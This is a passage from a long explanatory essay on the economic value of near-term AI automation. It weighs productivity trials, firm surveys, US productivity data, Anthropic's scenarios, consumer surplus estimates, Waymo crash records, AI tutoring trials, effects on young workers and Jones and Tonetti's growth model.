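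The trials suggest that Acemoglu's 27% is a reasonable average for tasks that suit AI, at least with the tools of 2022 to 2025. Newer models are much better, so the figure is probably too low for the tasks they can now do. But researchers tend to pick tasks that AI can help with and often show people how to use it, so the average can't be applied to all work. METR's result also gives reason to doubt any estimate that relies on people's own sense of how much time they saved.

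### What firms report

One such estimate comes from a US survey that Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming published in 2024. Workers who used generative AI said it saved them about 5–6% of their hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who never used it, the saving was about 1.4%, or a little under seven minutes of an eight-hour day, which is close to the ten minutes we started with. The workers may have used that time to do more work or to take longer breaks.

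Company executives report smaller gains. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but over 80% reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years. Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed almost 750 American finance chiefs and calculated productivity gains for 2025 of about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The finance chiefs expected these gains to roughly double in 2026. They also thought AI had raised productivity by considerably more than their firms' revenue showed.

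European data suggest a larger effect. Using surveys of over 12,000 firms from 2019 to 2024, Inaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4%. Well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI, which the researchers tried to correct for by matching European firms with similar American ones. The 4% applies only to adopters, so the effect on the whole economy would be smaller.

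In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They found no effect on either two years after the release of ChatGPT, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This is good evidence that AI had not yet disrupted these jobs, but weaker evidence about output, because a firm can produce more with the same staff on the same pay.

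### Is AI visible in US productivity?

US productivity has been growing quickly. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (8 December 2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, so longer periods are more informative. Productivity grew by 2.4% over the year to that quarter. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

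Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth in US productivity is due to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that a productivity take-off had become visible. Statisticians had cut their count of US jobs by about 403,000 while output stayed strong, and he estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average rate of the previous decade. Jason Furman, who had been sceptical, agreed in March, and Imas also sees signs of AI in the revised data. By contrast, the Penn Wharton model's estimate of AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2025 was only 0.01 percentage points. Lucia Mutikani (2026) reported in December, in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, that economists and policymakers expect large gains from spending on AI, which suggests that many of them think most of the effect is still to come.

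The timing suggests that AI did not cause most of the faster growth, which began three years before ChatGPT. The rate of 2.3% a year is also close to the average since 1947. Growth in the latest year was a little below the 2.8% that Furman cited in March, even though AI use had spread since then. Factory productivity fell slightly over the year, as one might expect if AI mainly helps office workers, but it had hardly grown since 2007, so the fall doesn't help settle the question.

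These statistics can't settle whether Acemoglu is right. If AI raises GDP by 1–1.5% over ten years, as he predicts, it adds at most 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of the latest annual growth, published in November in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was revised up by 0.3 points in December, twice that maximum. A contribution of 0.7 points a year would be easier to detect, but it would have to account for nearly all of the speed-up since 2019, including the part that came before the technology was in use.

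### Anthropic's three scenarios

The estimates so far take AI's abilities more or less as given. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues instead asked what would happen to the US economy by the start of 2030 if those abilities grew slowly, quickly or extremely quickly. They didn't assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
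|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that use in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
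| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy in the model grows by 2% a year and unemployment stays at 3.8%. The TFP figures follow almost directly from Hulten's theorem. In the substantial scenario, people use AI for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of all work. With a gain of 0.45 in the model's logarithmic units and a labour share of 60%, TFP rises by 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 3.2%, close to the exact answer. The modest scenario has about the same gain as Acemoglu's upper limit, but reaches it in roughly half the time.

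GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms in the model respond to AI by investing. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56% more capital than it would without AI. The researchers assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% increase in what owners can charge for using it. If it grew by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher rather than 32%.

The results also depend on the assumptions that AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, which employs 62% of workers, and that robotics does not advance. Another assumption is that office workers who lose their jobs find it harder to move into other occupations in the faster scenarios. Their search there is 17% as effective as that of people already in the field, falling to 8% and then 4% as the scenarios get faster. Employers outside office work also create new jobs faster in these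 scenarios, but not fast enough in the extreme scenario to prevent mass unemployment.

All three scenarios start from mid-2026, when the researchers put the affected share of tasks at 14% and the use of AI on those tasks at 10%, so AI was doing or helping with about 1.4% of the economy's work. To reach the 2030 values, that share would have to grow in three and a half years by a factor of about three in the modest scenario, nine in the substantial one and twenty in the extreme one. Growth in the substantial scenario would exceed the 4.7% GDP growth of the dot-com boom's best year. The 15.4% is the growth rate in the final year, after a steep rise, and growth from mid-2026 would average about 10% a year.

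Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR for *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that he expects AI to advance very fast but enter the economy more slowly than people think. Ordinary Americans are fairly optimistic about growth. When the researchers entered answers from a national survey into the model, the median respondent's expectations were very close to the substantial scenario.

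The scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* suggest that near-term automation would add between 1.6% and 8.3% to US GDP by 2030. The lower figure comes from the modest scenario, which clearly describes near-term automation. The upper figure comes from the substantial scenario and depends on AI spreading very fast. That scenario is harder to classify, because it assumes AI that can do about half of all knowledge work, which goes well beyond a modest improvement on today's models but falls short of AGI. The extreme scenario's 15.4% is excluded because it would probably require AI that improves itself. Some outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

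### What the calculation leaves out

Hulten's formula starts from what existing tasks cost. A product that nobody could make before has no earlier cost to reduce, so the formula gives it no value. Acemoglu considers new tasks the most promising way for AI to help workers, and gives the example of podcasts, which greatly increased the demand for news. He also warns that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, do harm. Tania Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested more in AI before 2018 grew faster. A typical difference in investment was associated with about 20% higher sales over eight years. These firms grew by offering more products, and their sales per worker didn't improve. The finance chiefs in Baslandze's survey likewise credited new products and better ways of reaching customers more than lower costs. But if a firm grows by taking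 customers from its rivals, the country gains less than the firm does.

The formula is also unreliable for large changes, because an activity's share of the economy changes as the activity gets cheaper. Suppose drafting contracts makes up 10% of a law firm's costs and AI makes it free. The firm can then do at most 11% more work with the same budget, since the other 90% of its costs remain, and further improvements in drafting add nothing. But if cheap drafting leads people to ask for contracts where they used to rely on verbal agreements, drafting can become a larger part of the economy, and the gain will be bigger than the formula predicts. Korinek and colleagues assume that demand responds only weakly, so in their model the work that AI can't do increasingly limits output. They also find that AI adds little to output by 2030 by speeding up research, but several of their reviewers suspect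 that they underestimate this effect.

The largest omission may be the reorganisation of work. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. To get the full benefit, a firm has to change how it reviews code, which takes training and planning that official statistics don't count as output. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and rise later, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanies software and computer hardware would put the level of US TFP 15.9% above the official figure.

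An experiment that gives people a new tool and leaves everything else unchanged can't measure what they would gain by reorganising. The Swedish screening trial is an exception because the researchers also changed the routine. They used AI to sort the scans by risk, and only the highest-risk scans still went to two radiologists. The 44% saving came from reading fewer scans twice and didn't require radiologists to read any scan faster.

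## What does near-term automation do for people's lives beyond output?

With AI support, the Swedish radiologists found 76 more cancers, and a woman whose cancer they caught early may live years longer. GDP includes the cost of her screening and treatment but not the extra years. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a car accident can even raise GDP because somebody has to pay for repairs. GDP also excludes unpaid work at home, so a machine that halved everyone's housework would add little to GDP beyond its own price.

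The economist Diane Coyle complained in December 2026 that almost all economic studies of AI look at how far it could raise productivity, and that few address "what the higher productivity will be for". In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), published by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, she argues that economic value comes from meeting people's needs, not from what a technology can do. In one of her examples, the labour needed to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries. Yet electricity generation makes up only about 2% of British GDP, partly because electricity is now so cheap, even though people could not easily do without it.

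Coyle's argument is a reason not to measure AI's worth by its contribution to GDP, whether that contribution turns out large or small, but it doesn't provide another measure.

### How much would people want for giving up AI?

One alternative is consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking American adults whether they would give up ChatGPT and all similar tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, which the researchers drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers gave them the share of users who would keep AI at each price, and from that they calculated an average value of $124.50 per user per month in March 2026. With about 115.3 million adult users, the annual total is

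$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion.

By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The growth since March came from new users, since the average value per user fell slightly. The July total is about 0.6% of US GDP and about thirteen times the $14.2 billion that the research firm Gartner expected consumers worldwide to spend on generative AI in 2025.

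People value AI very unevenly. Half of users would have given it up for about $11 a month. About 12% refused even $500, and the researchers counted their access as worth exactly $500. Those people account for 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the average, or nearly half. If everyone had valued AI as the median user did, the March total would have been about $16 billion.

The estimate may be too low, because the $500 cap hides how much the keenest users would want and people may have forgotten about the AI built into search engines and other services. It may also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and people usually ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, so some of the surplus may be the same gain that economists count as productivity, and the two can't simply be added together.

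Some of the value may also come from keeping up with other people. A student whose classmates all use AI might want a lot of money to go without it, but might lose much less if the whole class gave it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not done a full welfare analysis, since they leave out effects such as addiction and loss of expertise. Their figure is good evidence that many users value AI, but it provides little evidence about how AI affects everybody else.

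### Driverless cars

When a driverless car avoids hitting a pedestrian, the pedestrian benefits without being a customer, so a survey of users would miss much of what these cars are worth. Crash records are more useful. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its record with that of human drivers in the same areas.

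| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 93. The improvement was smaller in rear-end collisions, where Waymo had 48% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its staff. The latest, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles.

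The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's crash record independently. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, whereas people often don't tell the police about real crashes. So for the preprint *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read each report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The gap varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

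About half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why so few people got hurt. If the empty cars had carried passengers and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Neither comparison covers freeways or snow, or applies to other companies.

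There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. In the places that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 22 per billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo's true rate were half as high, we would expect three, but human drivers would also be in three or fewer by chance about one time in seven.

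A rough estimate of the deaths that wide adoption could prevent is

deaths now × share of miles that driverless cars take over × reduction in deaths per mile.

Between 36,000 and 40,000 people a year now die on American roads. The table uses 38,000, and the two reductions are assumptions.

| Share of US driving | Deaths avoided a year if the rate is 50% lower | If it is 80% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,900 | 3,000 |
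| 50% | 9,500 | 15,200 |
| 90% | 17,100 | 27,400 |

Even the first row of the table is a long way off, since Americans drive as many miles in about 45 minutes as Waymo has in its entire record. The early gains would probably be smaller than the table suggests because robotaxis start in cities, while rural roads are deadlier per mile. Cheap robotaxis might also increase traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the benefit. If driverless cars crashed 80% less often per mile, total crashes would rise only if they drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a bus journey probably adds risk.

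The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that standard, avoiding 9,500 deaths a year would be worth about $124 billion, two-thirds of the annual consumer surplus from all generative AI in the United States. That figure leaves out the benefits of fewer injuries and time freed from driving, as well as the losses of people who drive for a living.

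Getting there depends on other companies' cars being as safe as Waymo's. Researchers can't currently calculate crash rates for those companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS said the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### AI tutors

One-to-one tutoring is among the most effective ways to teach a struggling student, but it often costs several thousand dollars a year. An AI tutor costs very little, but randomised trials published in 2026 had conflicting results on whether it helps.

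Researchers measure the effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reported that students in Sierra Leone gained 0.26 SD in mathematics, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini in about half their mathematics lessons. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, students worked in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions. An outside firm wrote the tests, which matters because Google was evaluating its own product.

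*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students in comparable countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations (SD) in a year, so the gain is smaller than the figure in years suggests. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Stronger students gained more, and the estimates imply that a student who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

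Results were weaker in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools over two school years, where students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what other research predicts for the website without AI. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The programme was still good value at around $15 per student per year, though the gains may have come from the practice exercises rather than the tutor.

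Access to an AI tutor seems to have harmed students at the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower and participation on the course website 0.90 SD lower. The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to go to university. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the tutor, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students may have used the tutor instead of readings and exercises that would have taught them more. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions how to interpret its result.

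A larger university trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited the instructors of 55 classes with 7,200 students and randomly chose which classes would use AI first. Each instructor decided what to build. Some made tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview simulated clients. Scores on exams taken without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. The instructors had agreed to take part, so they were probably keener on AI than most, and nearly all taught applied science, technology or mathematics.

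The quality of the AI doesn't explain the pattern very well. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. In both trials with large gains, teachers built the AI into their own lessons. In Tennessee, students had to seek the tutor's help themselves, and most seldom did. This fits the idea that an AI tutor works when a teacher organises its use, but the trials also differed in age group, subject and country. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the study that found harm to college students with another by the same researcher, in which a little AI-powered practice may have helped struggling middle schoolers.

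### When output rises and people lose

Manipulative algorithms, which Acemoglu warns about, can make sales figures overstate the benefits of AI. A company that uses AI to keep people scrolling for another hour can sell more advertising, and its revenue looks like any other revenue even though the users may regret the lost time. Spending on defence against harmful uses can also count as output. If AI makes scams more convincing, households might spend $1 billion on protection that leaves them only as safe as they were before. Statisticians would count that $1 billion as consumption, just as they count food, but the households would have $1 billion less for things they wanted.

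Automation can also displace workers while saving very little, which Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Suppose a call-centre agent costs $20 an hour and software can do the same work for $19. The firm saves $1 an hour, but if the agent's next job pays $16, the agent loses $4, so together they are $3 an hour worse off. If the software cost $2 instead, the firm would save $18, more than enough to compensate the agent. The firm has a reason to automate in both cases because it does not bear the agent's loss. Even when the total gain is large, workers may not share it, and Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between income from capital and income from labour.

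Some so-so automation also moves work to people who aren't paid for it. A caller who spends twenty minutes getting past a chatbot to reach a human has done part of the company's work. No statistic includes that time, even though the company's accounts reflect the wages it saved.

### Young people looking for a first job

Economists have looked hardest for displacement among young workers, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers ("No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", August 2026). In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen (Banque de France, "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people",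 October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline", November 2026).

The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two, because a weak job market hurts young applicants whether or not AI is involved. But the French pattern is what we would expect if firms were keeping their existing staff and using AI to avoid hiring more. Layoff counts wouldn't show this, because they don't include people who never get a first job. The Danish finding that AI had not changed workers' pay or hours can't rule it out either, since it concerns people who already had jobs.

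People who can't get a first job may lose more than wages, because people learn much of their trade by doing its simpler tasks. AI could help newcomers learn, as it did in the customer-support study, where they gained the most from the assistant. Firms have more reason to hire new staff who become competent sooner, but less reason if the software can do the work without them.

### Which everyday uses are worth most?

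The most valuable everyday uses meet a serious need that people previously had no cheap way to meet, without shifting the burden onto someone else. Live captions for deaf people and voice control for people who can't use their hands do this, though neither will ever add much to GDP. AI support in breast screening does too. Driverless cars could have the largest effect if the reduction in injuries extends to deaths and to other kinds of road. Displaced drivers would need help finding other work, but the value of the lives saved should easily cover the cost.

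AI tutors are most promising where qualified teachers are scarce, as in Sierra Leone, though even there someone had to train the teachers and supply the tablets. Adding a chatbot to a course that already works may achieve nothing, and the Maryland trial is a reason to test it first. Help with writing and looking things up seems to have modest value for most people, since half of users would give it up for $11 a month.

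Replacing staff to save a few per cent is worth little to society and may do more harm than good. Automation that makes manipulation more effective harms society even if it sells well. The old claim that automating everyday tasks is worth too little to matter is hard to defend for driving, but it is more plausible for clerical work when the savings are small and the displaced workers can't find other jobs.

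## Do modest gains add up to something large?

Most savings, including those on clerical work, don't produce lasting faster growth by themselves. If software takes over a firm's forms this year, the firm can produce a little more every year from now on, but it can't automate the same forms again next year. Its output rises to a higher level and then grows at the old rate. Even a small saving could matter a great deal if it led to decades of faster growth, but that would require a further gain of similar size every year.

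### Fifty years of compounding

Acemoglu's ten-year estimate amounts to about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel's to about 0.7. The table shows how much each would add to income if the extra growth lasted ten years or fifty.

| Extra growth a year | Added income if it stops after ten years | Added income if it lasts fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | 0.7% | 3.6% |
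| 0.7 points | 7.2% | 42% |

The last column compounds annual gains of 0.07% and 0.7% over fifty years (1.0007^50 ≈ 1.036 and 1.007^50 ≈ 1.42). Ordinary growth of 2% a year multiplies income by about 2.7 over the same period. An extra 3.6% equals less than two years of that growth, while an extra 42% equals almost eighteen. None of the three economists made a fifty-year forecast, so the last column assumes that something keeps producing new gains long after the first ones.

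Federal Reserve researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) warn that the start of a long period of high growth is usually obvious only in hindsight. They also found that US total factor productivity (TFP) has grown little since a surge after the pandemic, even though output per hour has risen solidly. Output per hour can rise without TFP if firms give each worker more equipment, but that growth lasts only as long as firms keep adding equipment.

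### Electricity and steady growth

Electricity took over many everyday tasks, but its effects took decades to arrive. At first, factory owners saved some fuel by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, but they kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. The economic historian Paul David called the change "long-delayed and far from automatic" (quoted in Rinehart 2026, testimony to the US Senate's banking committee). Manufacturing productivity did not rise unusually fast until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

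Yet electricity did not permanently raise the growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and growth always returned to about the same rate.

That steady rate could mean that each technology gave the economy a single push and then faded. Jones suggested another explanation in a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). New ideas get harder to find, so growth would slow if nobody came up with the next big one. On this view, electricity added to growth for decades even though the growth rate did not rise.

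The same could happen with AI. Suppose growth would fall to 1.3% a year without AI, and AI adds 0.7 points. Statisticians would record the usual 2%, and sceptics could say that AI had changed nothing. Yet after fifty years, people would be about 41% richer than without it. To measure automation's contribution, we therefore need to estimate what growth would have been without it.

### Jones and Tonetti's model of automation

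Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti attempted such an estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), using a model with four main parts.

1. Production needs many tasks, and more of one can't make up for a lack of another. A restaurant with unlimited free dishwashing still needs a cook. Jones and Tonetti assume that when a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, firms use only about 3% more of it, so they spend less on it in total. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 0.3.
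2. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms use whichever costs less.
3. Machines get better at their tasks faster than people do. In US private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 3.6 percentage points a year or more.
4. Automation is the switch from people to machines. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing on the day. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task is now in the hands of something that improves quickly.

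Suppose a task costs $10 whether a person or a machine does it, so automating it saves nothing at first. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6% a year faster than the worker's, and wages and equipment prices don't change, then after twenty years the machine does the task for about half of what the worker would cost. The saving is by then large and still growing, so automating a task once can keep adding to output.

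In the model, TFP grows at a rate of

baseline growth + machines' share of income × machines' extra rate of improvement.

The baseline covers improvement in people's own work and everything else that affects productivity. For private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity growth was −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2% a year, nearly all of it from machines. The baseline of −0.1% is less surprising given that the statistics already account for better education. Jones and Tonetti doubt that today's graduates are much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

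The gain from improving machines fades if they keep doing the same tasks. As those tasks become cheaper, they take up a smaller share of spending, so further improvement matters less. Growth continues only if firms keep giving machines new tasks.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the historical rate on the tasks they already did. TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. The share of income going to machines and other capital would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual 42% in 2023. If machines had stopped taking on new tasks in 1987, later TFP growth would have been 57% lower in carmaking, 50% lower in retail and 20% lower in computer manufacturing.

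These percentages depend on what counts as automation's contribution. Jones and Tonetti include all the later improvement in machines on tasks automated after 1950. If they counted only the saving at the moment a task switched from people to machines, the contribution would be zero. They compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms, which depends on whether you count everything Google has ever done or only its first year.

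They also needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about a hundred essential tasks for an industry, such as assembling engines or painting car bodies. Each task had to be one that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. The tool then estimated how automated each task was at ten-year intervals, and they averaged the estimates, weighting every task equally. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

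The 87% estimate is only as reliable as that measure. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the machines' advantage in private business could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the published table gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. The estimate also depends on the elasticity. The loss falls to 57% at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% at 0.5, the value they used in January. A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen without further automation.

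Even the 57% figure supports the idea that modest gains add up. Hardly any task on such a list did much for the economy by itself, but together they may account for most of the productivity growth over seventy years. The list includes farm work and manufacturing as well as office work, though, so we can't conclude that automating forms and calendars would do the same.

### Weak links

The assumption that tasks can't replace one another also limits how much any one of them can add to total output. Economists call the tasks that hold output back weak links. Jones gives computing as an example. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, since somebody still has to decide which calculation to run. As the theory predicts, computers now earn a smaller share of income even though they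 are everywhere. According to Jones and Tonetti, their share in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%.

Suppose machines could do all the tasks in some part of the economy without limit and for nothing. If that part makes up a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% (1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02). The table gives the results for other elasticities, and for automating all work that people do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP.

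| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited free software | Gain from unlimited free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The gain from software is small in every row, but the gain from cognitive work varies widely and would be infinite at an elasticity of 1. Most estimates of how easily firms replace labour with machines are well below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be even lower.

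The calculation understates the gains because it holds the amount of all other work fixed, so the office workers whose tasks have become free contribute nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, output would rise by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain from free cognitive work would then be 78% instead of 19%, and the gain from free software would be about 3%. The actual gain from free cognitive work is probably between 19% and 78%, since some office workers would retrain, but an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

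Weak links also make losses larger than gains. Because electricity generation is such a small share of GDP, unlimited free electricity might add only a few per cent to output, but a month without any would stop almost everything. Jones applies this to the misuse of AI. The large benefits come only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, while someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for instance by hacking the financial system. He has separately modelled how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify.

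### Growth of 2.5%, or an explosion

For their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Firms spend part of their output on finding new ideas, which improve machines a lot and people a little. As better machines take over more tasks, output rises and more money goes into research. Jones and Tonetti ran the simulation with two sets of numbers.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth would rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% of tasks to people forever makes little difference over the next 75 years, but a great deal in the very long run. Growth explodes if every task is automated, but if some are reserved for people, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti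 assume people improve at their work.

If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't become infinite, so this last result means that each improvement speeds up the next until the equations no longer describe a possible economy.

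The simulations differ because the feedback is stronger in one than in the other. In the slower one, an extra 1% of output pays for enough research to raise income per person by another 0.95% in the long run, so each round of gains is slightly smaller than the last. In the faster one, the same extra 1% raises income by about 2%, so each round is larger. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error in the ChatGPT estimates could change the distant outcome from steady to explosive growth, though it would make little difference to anyone now working.

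*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar by Jones and Tonetti, reports that full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries in the January version, which was calibrated mainly to past automation in the wider economy. The numbers have continued to change, and Jones's slides for a talk in May showed growth of 13% by 2040 in the fast case. In his published essay, Jones describes his perspective as "inherently speculative" and likely to prove wrong on many dimensions (quoted in Kling, 2026).

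So far the US economy looks much more like the slow simulation. The fast one starts at 4.2% growth in 2020, but output per hour has grown by only 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. This doesn't rule out faster growth later, because AI that can do much office work has existed for only a small part of that period.

### Would the weak links really last?

Dominic Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there is "nothing particularly 'AI'" about the model. He was responding to the January draft, but most of his points also apply to the later one.

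One objection to the model is that inventors can choose what to work on. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas a real firm would pay most for a machine that relieved its worst bottleneck. This is a good point, but that incentive has existed for decades in expensive fields such as nursing, teaching and building, and inventors have made only slow progress in replacing the people who work in them. AI would have to make this work easier to automate as well as more profitable to automate.

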